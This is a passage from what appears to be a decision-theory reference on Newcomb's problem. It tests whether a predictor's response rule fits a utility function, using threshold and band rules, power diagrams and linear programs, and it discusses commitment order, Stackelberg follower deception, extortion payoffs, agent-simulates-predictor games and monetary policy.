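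Many other utility functions fit the same threshold. We could add a million to the predictor's utility whenever the agent one-boxes, whatever the predictor itself did. That raises the score of both responses equally and leaves D(x) alone. So the rule reveals how the predictor ranks its own responses, but nothing about how it would like the agent to behave. (This becomes important if the predictor chose its rule in advance for its effect on the agent, which Step 3 takes up.)

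A band rule fails this test because it fits only a utility function that makes the predictor indifferent between filling the box and leaving it empty, whatever x is. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if x is between 0.4 and 0.6. It leaves the box empty at 0.3 and 0.7, so D is zero or negative at both. Since D is a straight line, D(0.5) is the average of those two values, and it can't be negative because the predictor fills the box at 0.5. D must therefore be zero at all three points, and so zero everywhere.

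An agent that assumes otherwise can lose a lot. Suppose it has seen the predictor leave the box empty at x = 0.3 and fill it at x = 0.5. If it treats the predictor as a strategic player, it will infer that the box is full at every x above 0.5. It might then choose x = 0.7 to be safe and average $300. An agent that knew the rule would choose x = 0.4 and average $1,000,600.

### Rules that fit only through ties

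Two rules from earlier in this reference are extreme thresholds. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so it fills the box only at x = 1. The rule in *How to formalize predictors* fills the box unless two-boxing is certain. In the table, leaving the box empty always scores 0.

| The predictor fills the box if | Filling it for a one-boxer | Filling it for a two-boxer | Expected utility of filling | Predictor is indifferent at |
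|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | x − 0.9 | x = 0.9 |
| x = 1 | 0 | −1 | x − 1 | x = 1 |
| x > 0 | 1 | 0 | x | x = 0 |

All three fit, but the tie matters much more in some than in others. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) repeats the standard justification that the leader can often force the favourable choice by changing its policy very slightly. This is true of the 0.9 threshold, where an agent who doesn't trust the predictor to fill the box at exactly 0.9 can one-box with probability 0.9001 and lose ten cents.

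Under the third rule, the predictor breaks the tie against the agent. If it broke the tie the usual way, it would fill the box even at x = 0, and the agent would two-box and collect $1,001,000. The agent has no best policy because the predictor instead leaves the box empty at x = 0.

Nozick's rule is the fragile one, because the agent's million depends entirely on what the predictor does when it is indifferent. The predictor gains nothing by filling the box correctly and loses by filling it wrongly, so it is indifferent when x = 1 and otherwise prefers to leave the box empty. No nearby policy would make it strictly prefer to fill, so the usual justification for favourable tie-breaking doesn't apply. Even the slightest penalty for filling would leave the box empty for everyone, while a reward of 0.001 for a correct fill would lead the predictor to fill it for anyone with x above about 0.999.

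No choice of payoffs removes these ties. Frongillo and Kash prove that if a response is the only best one everywhere on a segment of policies except at one endpoint, it must also be a best response at that endpoint. They use this to show, for example, that no payment scheme can get an expert to name the smallest range that has a given chance of containing the outcome. For Nozick's predictor, leaving the box empty is the best response for every x below 1, so it must also be a best response at x = 1.

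Nozick can also be read differently. His 1969 footnote concerns agents who *consciously* randomise, for instance by flipping a coin or by letting the colour of the next object they see decide, so he seems to be objecting to a method of choosing. If we count "let a coin decide" as a third action beside one-boxing and two-boxing, the predictor reads a single predicted action, and the recipe of ones and zeros fits its rule with no ties. But such a predictor might leave the box empty for someone who flips a two-headed coin, even though that person's x is 1. Whether Nozick's predictor is a convincing player thus depends on a choice made in Step 1.

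### A chance of the million, or a share of it

Bell and colleagues' predictor puts M in the box with probability x. A different predictor could always put M × x in the box. If M is $1,000,000, an agent with x = 0.8 has an 80% chance of finding $1,000,000 with the first predictor and is sure to find $800,000 with the second. Its expected payoff is x × M + (1 − x) × K with either predictor, so an agent that cares only about average winnings has no reason to distinguish between them.

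Only the second predictor could be a player who knows x. The first one randomises at every x strictly between 0 and 1, and randomising is a best response only if both options are equally good. So D(x) would have to be zero for all those values, which would again make the predictor totally indifferent.

For the second predictor, let s be the share of the million that it puts in the box, and let y be 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. Suppose the predictor's utility is −(s − y)², so that it loses the square of its error. Its expected utility is

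−x(s − 1)² − (1 − x)s² = −(s − x)² − x(1 − x).

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the predictor does best by setting s = x, and the amount in the box is M × x. Statisticians rely on the same fact when they fit averages by least squares. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) states that squared loss elicits the mean. At x = 0.8, this predictor's expected loss is 0.16, compared with 0.32 if it filled the box at random with probability 0.8.

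The first predictor can still be a player if it knows less. As noted in Step 1, a predictor that wants to be right and has seen only one sample predicts the action it saw, and so fills the box with probability x. For instance, if it starts out thinking every x is equally likely, it estimates x at 2/3 after seeing the sample one-box and 1/3 after seeing it two-box.

This explanation depends on the predictor's prior beliefs and on its stakes. If it was already almost sure that x was near 0.9, one sample would not change its mind, and it would fill the box regardless. If it starts with a flat prior and a wrong fill hurts it nine times as much as a correct fill helps, as with the 0.9 threshold, it never fills the box after one sample. It needs eight one-boxing samples in a row to bring its estimate up to 0.9. An agent who sticks to x = 0.9 against a predictor that takes eight samples finds a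 full box only 43% of the time and averages about $430,600. The agent's best policy is now to one-box every time (x = 1), because the predictor sees less, even though its goals are unchanged.

### Stakes in several draws, or in the policy itself

Suppose next that the predictor puts in 4M × x(1 − x). The box then holds the full million for an agent who tosses a fair coin and nothing for an agent who is certain of its action. A utility function over the predictor's response and a single action fits this rule only if it makes the predictor indifferent between all the amounts. Under such a function, each amount's score is a straight line in x. The empty box is best at x = 0 and at x = 1, so it is best everywhere in between. Every other amount is also best at some x strictly between 0 and 1, so its line meets the empty box's line there and never rises above it. Two straight lines that meet inside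 the range without crossing must coincide, so every amount has the same score as the empty box at every x.

The quantity x(1 − x) is the variance of the agent's action if we count one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. Variance is the textbook example of a quantity that no payment scheme can elicit from a single observation, but Casalaina-Martin and colleagues point out that two independent observations are enough. If the agent plays twice, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, then ½(y₁ − y₂)² is ½ when the choices differ and 0 when they match, so its expected value is x(1 − x). A predictor that loses the squared error between its report and this quantity does best by reporting x(1 − x), and that report can determine the amount in the box.

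A utility function also fits the band rule if the predictor's payoff can depend on two plays. Suppose the predictor gets 0.52 for filling the box if the two choices differ, −0.48 for filling it if they match, and 0 for leaving it empty. The choices differ with probability 2x(1 − x), so the expected payoff from filling the box is 2x(1 − x) − 0.48. This is zero at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 and positive in between. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues make the equivalent point that one can pay an expert to report honestly whether a variance is high or low, provided there are two observations to check the report against.

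For rules with two responses, we can count how many draws a utility function would need. With m independent draws, the advantage of filling is a polynomial in x of degree at most m, so it changes sign at most m times. A threshold rule switches once and needs one draw, while a band switches twice and needs two. A predictor that switched seven times would need a stake in seven plays, and we could reasonably ask what those plays were. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses only once, so even a second draw would require something like a rematch or an independent copy of the agent.

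Even two draws aren't enough for some rules. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that no score based on two draws elicits the fourth central moment, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. A claim that the predictor has a stake in two plays can therefore still be false.

If utility may depend on the policy in any way, every rule that assigns a definite response to each x fits, because we can give the predictor 1 for making that response and 0 otherwise. The band and the variance rule both fit, and so would a rule that fills the box only when the third decimal of x is 7. (The random fill still requires a tie at every x strictly between 0 and 1, unless the predictor's utility also depends on its own probability of filling the box.) Such a utility function only restates the rule, so the agent can't use it to infer the response to a policy it hasn't already seen.

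Utility that depends on the policy can be reasonable. For example, a person might resent it when others gamble with them and leave the box empty for that reason. Anyone who proposes this should express the resentment as a specific function, such as a penalty proportional to x(1 − x), and then check whether it fits the rule.

### More actions and more responses

With two actions, the policies lie on a line, and you can check a rule by finding the points where its response changes. With three actions, the policies fill a triangle, with a corner for each policy that always chooses the same action. The rule divides this triangle into regions, one for each response. Each region must be convex for a utility function to fit the rule, but convexity doesn't guarantee that one fits.

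The exact condition involves power diagrams. To draw one, give each response j a point sⱼ, called its site, and a number wⱼ, called its weight. The sites may lie outside the triangle. Each policy x then belongs to the response for which

‖x − sⱼ‖² − wⱼ

is smallest, where ‖x − sⱼ‖ is the distance from x to the site. If all the weights are equal, every policy simply goes to the nearest site. Raising one response's weight makes its region larger.

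Frongillo and Kash, generalising a result of Lambert and Shoham, prove that a rule with finitely many responses fits exactly when its regions form a power diagram. (The regions include their borders, where neighbouring responses tie.) The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying out the expression gives

‖x‖² − 2 sⱼ·x + ‖sⱼ‖² − wⱼ,

where sⱼ·x multiplies the two lists of coordinates entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term is the same for every response and can't affect which one wins. So the winner is the response with the highest value of 2 sⱼ·x + wⱼ − ‖sⱼ‖². This is linear in the agent's probabilities, which makes it an expected utility, and one can read the payoffs straight off it. To go the other way, start from the payoffs, halve them to get the sites, and set each weight to ‖sⱼ‖².

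*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a simple example that passes the test. A forecaster names the most likely of sun, rain and snow, and earns 1 if the forecast is right. The sites are the corners of the triangle of probability distributions over the three outcomes, and the weights are equal. A predictor that guesses the agent's most likely action passes for the same reason.

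Birmpas and colleagues give an example of a division of the triangle into three convex regions that no table of payoffs can produce. In a Newcomb-like problem, it corresponds to the following rule. The agent may one-box, two-box or walk away. The predictor fills the box if the probability of one-boxing is at least one half. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty if two-boxing is at least as likely as walking away, and cancels the game if walking away is more likely. This rule sounds as reasonable as the previous one, and a programmer might well write a predictor this way, as a short list of checks.

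The problem arises on the line where the agent one-boxes with probability 1/2. On one half of this line, the fill region borders the empty region, so the predictor is indifferent between filling the box and leaving it empty. The difference between two expected utilities is linear, so if it is zero on half of the line, it is zero on all of it. On the other half, the predictor is indifferent between filling and cancelling, so that tie also extends to the whole line. Leaving the box empty and cancelling are therefore equally good everywhere on the line. They are also equally good along their own border, which runs in a different direction. Because the difference between their expected utilities is linear and is zero on two crossing lines, it is zero over the whole triangle.

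So the predictor would have to be indifferent between leaving the box empty and cancelling the game, whatever the agent does. It could still strictly prefer filling the box when one-boxing is likely. This partial indifference is easier to overlook than total indifference because the utility function explains part of the predictor's behaviour. But the function doesn't explain the choice between an empty box and a cancelled game, so an agent that has to predict that choice needs the rule itself.

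This failure is often visible as a T-junction, where the border between two regions stops partway along the straight edge of a third. Power diagrams never have T-junctions, but some divisions without them fail too. For example, a triangular region might have three regions around it, separated by borders that start at its corners. If a utility function fits, all three outer responses score the same at the point where two of these borders would cross if extended inwards, so the third must pass through that point too. Twisting the borders slightly, like the blades of a pinwheel, means they no longer meet at one point, and then no utility function fits without some indifference.

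One can picture each response's expected utility as a flat sheet above the triangle. The predictor always picks the response whose sheet is highest, and the highest parts of the sheets form a convex surface with flat faces. Each region is the area directly below one face. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) restates Aurenhammer's theorem that power diagrams are exactly the divisions one can lift into a convex polyhedron in this way. The pinwheel has no such lift because its faces would not join up.

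For anything larger, a computer can do the checking. Borgwardt and Frongillo reduce the question to a linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve quickly. Suppose region i lies on the side of its border with region j where aᵢⱼ·x ≤ bᵢⱼ. The program looks for a site sᵢ and a number gᵢ for each response, and a scaling factor λᵢⱼ for each border, such that

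sⱼ − sᵢ = λᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ,

gⱼ − gᵢ = λᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ,

λᵢⱼ ≥ 1.

The published version has sᵢ − sⱼ in the first line, which gives the same yes-or-no answer but reverses the signs of the sites. If a solution exists, sᵢ·x − gᵢ is an expected utility for response i that fits the rule. Only borders inside the set of possible policies count. The third line excludes λ = 0, which would let neighbouring responses have the same site and so allow indifference again. Requiring 1 instead of a smaller positive number doesn't change whether a solution exists, because we can multiply all the utilities by a constant.

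The program fails for the list-of-questions predictor. We can describe each policy by its probabilities of one-boxing and two-boxing, since the third probability follows from them. Both borders of the fill region have the direction (−1, 0), so the sites for the other two responses differ from the fill site only in the first coordinate and share the same second coordinate. But the border between leaving the box empty and cancelling has the direction (−1, −2), so their second coordinates must differ by 2λ. Both conditions hold only if λ = 0, which the program forbids.

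Borgwardt and Frongillo warn that the program works only on regions with flat sides and needs a description of those sides. If a region has a curved border inside the triangle, the rule has already failed for a predictor with a stake in one play.

If the predictor's payoffs are known except that each response has its own fixed amount subtracted from its payoff, it is enough to compare policies two at a time. This is a theorem by Saks and Yu, for which Frongillo and Kash give a new proof. For any two policies that earn different responses, moving from the first policy to the second must raise the payoff of the second policy's response by at least as much as it raises the payoff of the first policy's response. If every pair passes this test, some set of fixed amounts makes the whole rule optimal.

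### Working from a record of past cases

Someone studying a real predictor will usually have a record of what it did but no statement of its rule. If the predictor has two possible responses, the test is whether a hyperplane separates the policies for which it filled the box from those for which it didn't. The hyperplane is a point if the agent has two actions, a line if it has three and a plane if it has four. Suppose the predictor filled the box at x = 0.7 and 0.95 and left it empty at 0.2 and 0.6. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 fits. If the predictor then leaves the box empty at 0.8, no threshold fits.

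Here is a record with three actions that no line separates.

| One-box | Two-box | Walk away | Predictor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Fills the box |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Fills the box |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Leaves it empty |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Leaves it empty |

The first two policies average to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and so do the last two. If filling the box is best for the first two and leaving it empty is best for the last two, then both responses are best at that shared average, so they tie there. By linearity they also tie in all four cases, which makes the predictor indifferent under every policy. Ties aside, every refutation depends on some average of the filled cases equaling some average of the empty ones. With more than two responses, each case gives one inequality for each response the predictor did not choose, and a linear program searches for payoffs that satisfy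 all the inequalities.

A short record is a weak test. With two actions, some utility function always fits the predictor's responses to two different policies. With three actions, the same is true of three policies unless they lie on one line. The least informative record contains only agents who were certain what they would do. Their policies are the corners of the triangle, and some utility function fits any deterministic response to them, just as it did for a predictor that reads a single action. Newcomb's problem usually comes with this kind of record, in which a thousand people firmly took one box or both and the predictor was right about nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that the predictor is accurate, but not evidence that it has goals.

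A longer record that fits a utility function is better evidence that the predictor is a strategic player, but a machine programmed to fill the box whenever x ≥ 0.9 would also pass this test. Only a change in the stakes or the options would distinguish the two. Until such a change, an agent can safely use the fitted utility function as a compact description of either.

If the record fails this test, the predictor is not a player that knows x, has a stake in a single play and always picks its best response. It could still be another kind of player, and these possibilities are worth checking. The predictor may see only samples or have a stake in several plays. It may also have committed to its rule in advance (Step 3), made mistakes (Step 4), settled for responses that were good enough (Step 5), or been unable to consider the true description of the agent (Step 6). In the meantime, the agent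 can work directly from the response rule.

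## Step 3: decide who commits and who responds

Defining a game requires an order of play as well as a utility function that fits the predictor's rule, because the same payoffs can lead to different outcomes depending on who commits first. The opening section compared two orders for a predictor that scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In a third order, the predictor commits first, to a response rule rather than to a full or empty box. The agent then learns the rule and picks the policy that does best against it.

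| Who commits | Agent's best policy | Agent's average | Predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits to a policy and the predictor responds | x = 0.5 | $1,000,500 | Half the time |
| Nobody; both choose independently | x = 0 | $1,000 | Always |
| The predictor commits to filling the box only at x = 1 | x = 1 | $1,000,000 | Always |

(At x = 0.5 the predictor is indifferent. An agent who doesn't trust it to fill the box can go very slightly higher.)

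This predictor does worst as a follower, because the agent lowers x to one half and leaves the predictor guessing the result of a coin toss. It would do much better by announcing Nozick's rule, under which anyone who randomises finds an empty box. Step 2 could fit that rule only through a tie, but the rule makes sense as a commitment because it removes the agent's reason to randomise. The commitment is hard to keep, because if an agent chooses x = 0.6 anyway, the predictor would be right 60% of the time by filling the box and only 40% of the time by following the rule.

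A predictor that chooses its rule in advance can also act on goals that don't affect a follower's behavior. As we saw in Step 2, adding a million to a follower's utility whenever the agent one-boxes changes none of its responses. A follower takes the agent's policy as given, so it can't act on a preference for one-boxing, but a predictor that commits first can choose a rule that rewards one-boxing. An agent facing such a predictor would like to know what the predictor wants it to do, but it can't learn this from the predictor's responses to fixed policies.

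### How the literature divides

Most of the argument over Newcomb's problem concerns the first two rows of the table. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) compare a two-boxer to a firm in Cournot's model of competition, which chooses its output while treating its rival's output as fixed. A one-boxer reasons like a Stackelberg leader, except that the predictor reacts before the agent chooses. If the agent had been going to choose differently, the predictor would have foreseen it and acted differently. Fourny and colleagues consider both camps rational.

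The paper then analyzes games in which everyone reasons like a one-boxer and everyone knows it. In one example, Peter can trade with Mary or walk away, which gives both of them 0. If he trades, Mary can keep her side of the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In the usual analysis, which works backwards from the last move, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. A one-boxing Mary reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and walked away. She therefore keeps her word, and Peter, who expects this, trades with her. Peter is a predictor with obvious goals and he moves first, but Mary is effectively the leader because he responds to the choice he predicts she will make.

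Fourny and colleagues prove that if the players in a game of this kind see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes, the game has exactly one such solution, and no other outcome is better for everyone. But the proof assumes that the players reason as one-boxers and know this about each other, which a two-boxer would dispute. By the time Mary chooses, Peter has already traded, so a two-boxer in her place would take the 2.

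Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor chooses the probability that it predicts one-boxing if the agent one-boxes, and the probability that it does so if the agent two-boxes. It therefore sets a full response rule, but only for those two definite actions. In the two-boxer's game, each side chooses a single probability.

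These descriptions conflict when the agent randomises. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent tosses a fair coin. The agent will then two-box in 90% of the cases where the predictor expected two-boxing and in 10% of the cases where it didn't, so the choice isn't independent of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford prove that, for any accuracy above one half, the two are independent only if the agent is certain what it will do. They add that the argument also holds if the prediction doesn't come first. The predictor could instead watch the agent choose, and a two-boxer would then have to believe that the agent can hide its choice completely.

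The order of events is central for Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, who puts both orders into one game. The predictor first puts an amount B in the opaque box, which is either M or nothing. The agent chooses without seeing it. The agent believes that, with probability p, the predictor will then learn its policy and be able to change the contents. One-boxing is worth

pM + (1 − p)B,

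and two-boxing is worth

K + (1 − p)B.

The term containing B is the same in both, so a risk-neutral agent should one-box if p, the probability it assigns to the predictor still being able to react, is at least K/M. With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 0.001.

Weber assumes very little about the predictor's payoffs. The predictor loses something if the box's contents don't match the agent's policy, and nothing else affects its payoff. As in Nozick's version, it counts an empty box as the right match for anyone who randomises. It knows p, so it starts with a full box if p is above 0.001 and an empty one if p is below, and it is right every time. A perfect record is therefore no evidence about the order of moves, because a predictor that never gets a second move would have one too.

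The assumption about randomisers affects the threshold. If the predictor cared only about predicting the actual choice correctly, it would respond to x = 0.5 by filling the box. One-boxing half the time would then beat two-boxing whenever p is above 0.0005.

The agent's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose the agent values money at the square of its amount, and so likes gambling, and p = 0.001. It does better by one-boxing if the box starts empty and by two-boxing if the box starts full, so the predictor's first placement is wrong either way. Weber finds that a predictor using a definite strategy can then predict correctly only by threatening never to fill the box, even after seeing the agent one-box. That threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would make the prediction wrong.

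Weber reports a single equilibrium for risk-averse agents, but there seem to be two over part of the range. For example, with p = 0.01, an agent who values money by its square root prefers the certain $1,000 if it expects the box to start empty, so an empty box is correct. If it expects the box to start full, it one-boxes to avoid losing the million, so a full box is correct.

A more basic worry is that Newcomb's story rules out a second chance. Someone who believes the story has p = 0 and should two-box, so Weber's solution recommends one-boxing only to people who doubt the story a little. The solution is more useful if p is the chance that the predictor's response depends on the agent's policy, whether through foresight or hindsight. Then p is the same quantity as s in Step 1, the amount by which one-boxing raises the chance of a full box, and has the same threshold of 0.001. This reading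 also removes most of the conflict with Wolpert and Benford, though a causal decision theorist will still object that only hindsight should count.

### An extortionist who predicts

The order of commitment matters more when both sides would like to go first. In the ransomware version of Bomb from Step 2, an extortionist decides whether to encrypt a company's data. Suppose the extortionist gains 100 if the company pays, loses 25 if the company refuses, and gets 0 if it doesn't attack. Suppose also that paying costs the company 100 and losing the data costs it 1,000. Each cell gives the company's payoff, then the extortionist's.

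| | Extortionist attacks | Extortionist doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Company would pay** | −100; 100 | 0; 0 |
| **Company would refuse** | −1,000; −25 | 0; 0 |

If the company would refuse with probability q, an attack is worth 100(1 − q) − 25q = 100 − 125q to the extortionist. It therefore attacks if q is below 0.8, is indifferent at 0.8, and doesn't attack if q is higher.

Suppose first that the extortionist responds to the company's policy. The company can then avoid the attack by refusing with any probability above 0.8. Being willing to pay has no benefit when there is no attack, so the company, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, gains nothing by staying close to the threshold and might as well always refuse.

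If both sides choose independently, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the extortionist attacks and the company pays. In the other, the company would refuse with probability at least 0.8 and the extortionist doesn't attack. The payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. Game theorists often discard the peaceful equilibrium because it rests on a threat the company wouldn't want to carry out, since paying saves it 900 once it has lost access to its data.

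Now suppose the extortionist commits to attacking regardless of the company's policy. The company does best to pay, and the extortionist collects 100. A company that had planned to refuse, expecting refusers to be left alone, would lose 1,000 by sticking to its plan. The extortionist would lose 25, but it expects the company to give in first. If the company has irrevocably committed to refusing and the extortionist to attacking, both get their worst outcome in the table.

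Such a commitment is credible only if the extortionist would still attack a company it knows will refuse. The extortionist can ensure this by releasing malware that spreads by itself and can't be recalled, or by caring about its reputation. Each attack on a refuser costs 25 and each additional payer brings in 100, so attacking refusers is worthwhile if, on average, every four attacks persuade at least one future company to pay instead of refusing. That could be true of a gang with many potential victims who hear about each other's experiences, but it is unlikely for someone who attacks once and disappears.

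An extortionist that has committed to attacking everyone doesn't need predictions. The predictor in Bomb spares those it expects to refuse, so it hasn't made this commitment. If the company has good evidence that refusers were spared, it can treat the extortionist as a follower. If every company on record paid, there is no such evidence, and both kinds of extortionist would have produced the same history.

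The company's own commitment needs the same scrutiny. The company may break a public promise never to pay the first time it is attacked. A law against ransom payments might make the promise more believable. With good backups, the company could do without the promise, since it has no reason to pay if it would lose less than 100 by refusing.

### Displayed rules and invented payoffs

Committing to attack everyone is one example of a follower choosing which rule to show the leader. Birmpas and colleagues ask how much a follower can achieve this way. In their model, the leader knows its own payoffs but has to learn the follower's, either by observing its responses or by asking directly. The follower knows this and can behave throughout as if its payoffs were different.

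If the follower may display any rule, it picks the policy it wants from the leader and its response to that policy. It answers every other policy with the response that is worst for the leader. The leader complies if the proposed outcome is at least as good as its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. If the outcome is worse, the leader can take the guaranteed payoff instead. So the follower can bring about every outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others.

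In Newcomb's problem, the agent can guarantee itself $1,000 by two-boxing. A predictor could therefore get it to adopt any policy by offering a full box in return. If the predictor fills the box only at x = 0.37, the agent will one-box 37% of the time and average $1,000,630, since every other policy earns at most $1,000. But no displayed rule will get the agent to one-box when doing so would get it an empty box, because it would earn less than the guaranteed $1,000.

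The test in Step 2 won't always expose this sort of thing. Filling the box only at x = 0.37 does fail the test, and Birmpas and colleagues mention that a leader might detect deception if the policies that earn each response don't form suitable convex regions. But they also prove that the follower doesn't need such a rule. It can bring about any outcome achievable with an arbitrary rule by inventing a payoff table and best-responding to that, and a computer can find the table efficiently.

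Their recipe is easy to follow when there are only two responses. Suppose the predictor wants the agent to choose x = 0.4 and find a full box, which would give the agent M + 0.6K. The predictor pretends that the advantage of filling the box equals the amount by which the agent's payoff with a full box falls short of this target:

(M + 0.6K) − (M + (1 − x)K) = K(x − 0.4).

This is positive when x is above 0.4 and negative when it is below, so the invented payoffs produce a threshold rule with t = 0.4.

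The band rule from Step 2, which fills the box only for x between 0.4 and 0.6, leads to the same outcome. The agent's best policy against it is x = 0.4, worth $1,000,600, as it is against a threshold player with t = 0.4. If an agent experimented at low values of x, settled on 0.4 and has found a full box ever since, its record fits the threshold player's payoffs perfectly, even though the predictor may not have those payoffs. Mistaking the band rule for a threshold player costs the agent nothing while it stays at 0.4, but it would be expensive above 0.6, where the band rule leaves the box empty.

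A predictor's record can also match payoffs it doesn't have because it is pretending to have them. For example, the predictor that wants only to be right could behave as if a correct fill gained it 0.01 and a wrong fill lost it 0.99, which puts the threshold at 0.99. The agent would then choose x = 0.99 and average $1,000,010, and the predictor would be right 99% of the time, compared with half the time if it were honest. No set of past responses could expose the pretense, because each one is a best response under the pretended payoffs.

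When several policies are equally good for the leader, the follower can't make it choose the one the follower prefers. Birmpas and colleagues show that this is usually a minor obstacle. Unless two of the leader's actions tie for best against some response, the follower can ensure that the leader has only one best choice and that its outcome is as close to the follower's ideal as the follower likes.

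Pretending hurts the predictor when the leader doesn't cooperate. If an agent keeps to x = 0.9, the predictor with the pretended threshold has to leave the box empty and be right only 10% of the time. It will accept this only if someone whose opinion matters to it is watching. In a last encounter, or one that nobody else will hear of, it would do better to drop the pretence and fill the box. An agent that has inferred a threshold of 0.99 from a long public record should therefore be careful about applying it to a private one-off case.

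The leader can sometimes defend itself. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol only one of two conservation areas and a poacher who picks one to raid. The poacher's payoffs depend on current black-market prices, and he is equally likely to be type A or type B. Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol the first area three quarters of the time, which is worth 0.5 to her and 0 to the poacher. Against a known type B, she should split her time equally, which is worth 0 to her. Type A gains much more than type B from a successful raid on the first area, so he wants it less well guarded. If he imitates type B, the ranger splits her time equally and he gets 1 instead of 0.

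The ranger's best defence is to commit to a menu, with one patrol schedule for each type that the poacher might appear to be. She keeps both schedules almost as they were, but shifts the one for type B very slightly so that a real type B would raid the second area. To keep imitating type B, type A would then have to raid the second area too, and he would do better to behave as himself. The shift lowers the ranger's payoff against type B by 0.005, but she averages 0.2475, compared with 0 if she had ignored the deception. The usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour would have ruled out this defence, which works because type B raids the area that is slightly worse for the ranger.

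Invented payoffs don't always harm the leader. Gan and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. If the leader can commit only to a definite action, it cooperates, and both get −1 instead of −2. (A leader that could commit to odds would cooperate only half the time, and then the follower would gain nothing by pretending.)

### An agent that can compute the prediction

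So far the agent has known the predictor's rule but not the prediction. An agent with much more computing power than the predictor might work out the prediction before choosing. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes this as a type of problem where extra computing power seems to hurt. Decision theorists call it "agent simulates predictor", and the post quotes Gary Drescher's statement of it.

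Whatever prediction the agent calculates, it can get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor isn't powerful enough to simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument and conclude that the agent will two-box whatever the prediction. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* works through a formal version, in which the agent has a more powerful imaginary computing device than the predictor, and the predictor reasons from stronger mathematical axioms. The predictor proves that each of its two possible predictions would lead the agent to two-box, so it doesn't fill the box.

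The agent becomes the follower by acting on the prediction, just as if the boxes were transparent. Its policy of taking both boxes whatever the prediction earns $1,000, as in Step 1. To lead, it would have to settle on one-boxing before doing the calculation, or do the calculation and ignore the result. The predictor would also have to be able to recognise that it had done so.

In a second example, both players have goals. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another forum post, quotes it from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), who credit it to Slepnev. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the program, but she knows how well it can predict her, and reasons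 that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1. She writes 9 and gets $9, while the program gets $1 despite being the better predictor.

Commenters on the post disagree about whether the human has committed to anything. One objects that she has only made a move. Another replies that a perfect predictor makes her decision equivalent to a binding commitment, because it removes her other options from consideration. The second commenter seems right about how this game works, since the result would be the same if the human showed her number and left the room. Several compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't swerve wins, and one commenter points out that a rock on the accelerator would do as well.

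The human's advantage doesn't require perfect prediction. The post also considers a smaller game in which the numbers may total at most 3. Writing 1 earns the human $1 whether the program writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns her $2 if the program predicts this and writes 1, and nothing otherwise. So she should write 2 if the program is right more than half the time.

But the program loses only because it is a follower that always gives its best response to the number it foresees. If it could commit to a rule, its foresight would become an advantage. The human's guaranteed payoff in the larger game is 0, so by the result of Birmpas and colleagues the program could bring about any outcome it liked. For instance, it could commit to writing 9 if the human writes 1, and 10 if she writes anything else. Her best number would then be 1. The program would have to follow this rule even when it foresaw a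 9 and could get a dollar by writing 1. The human would also have to know the rule before choosing, because if she wrote 9 without knowing it, both would get nothing.

### Governments and the people who forecast them

In economic policy, the predictors have goals. Weber reports that Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) and Broome (1989) saw a version of Newcomb's problem in government policies whose effects depend on whether the public expects them. In Broome's example, the government is the agent, which decides whether to expand the money supply, and the public is the predictor. The table shows the results and how the government ranks them.

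| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Government expands** | More employment (best) | Inflation (third) |
| **Government doesn't expand** | No change (second) | Recession (worst) |

Expanding the money supply is better for the government whatever the public expects, just as taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. The public can work this out, so it expects expansion, and the result is inflation. The government would have preferred no change, but it can't achieve that by deciding afresh each time. Weber connects this with the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), who showed that a government does worse when it can't commit to its future actions.

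Treating the public as a strategic player is reasonable here. Workers and firms who agree on wages for the coming year lose money if they misjudge inflation. They have reason to forecast more carefully when the stakes rise and to revise their forecasts when the government's incentives change. But millions of separate people cannot jointly commit to a response rule designed to influence the government. So either the public responds to the government's policy, or the two sides choose independently.

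Which of these applies depends on what the public can see. If a law or an independent central bank visibly prevents expansion, people will expect none, and the government gets its second-best result. Suppose instead that a finance minister reasons like a one-boxer and privately decides not to expand, trusting the public to foresee it. If people base their forecasts on the government's incentives rather than on the minister's thinking, they will still expect expansion. The government will then have acted as a leader even though the public wasn't responding to its choice, and the result is a recession, the worst outcome in the table.

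## Step 4: allow for errors and costs of prediction

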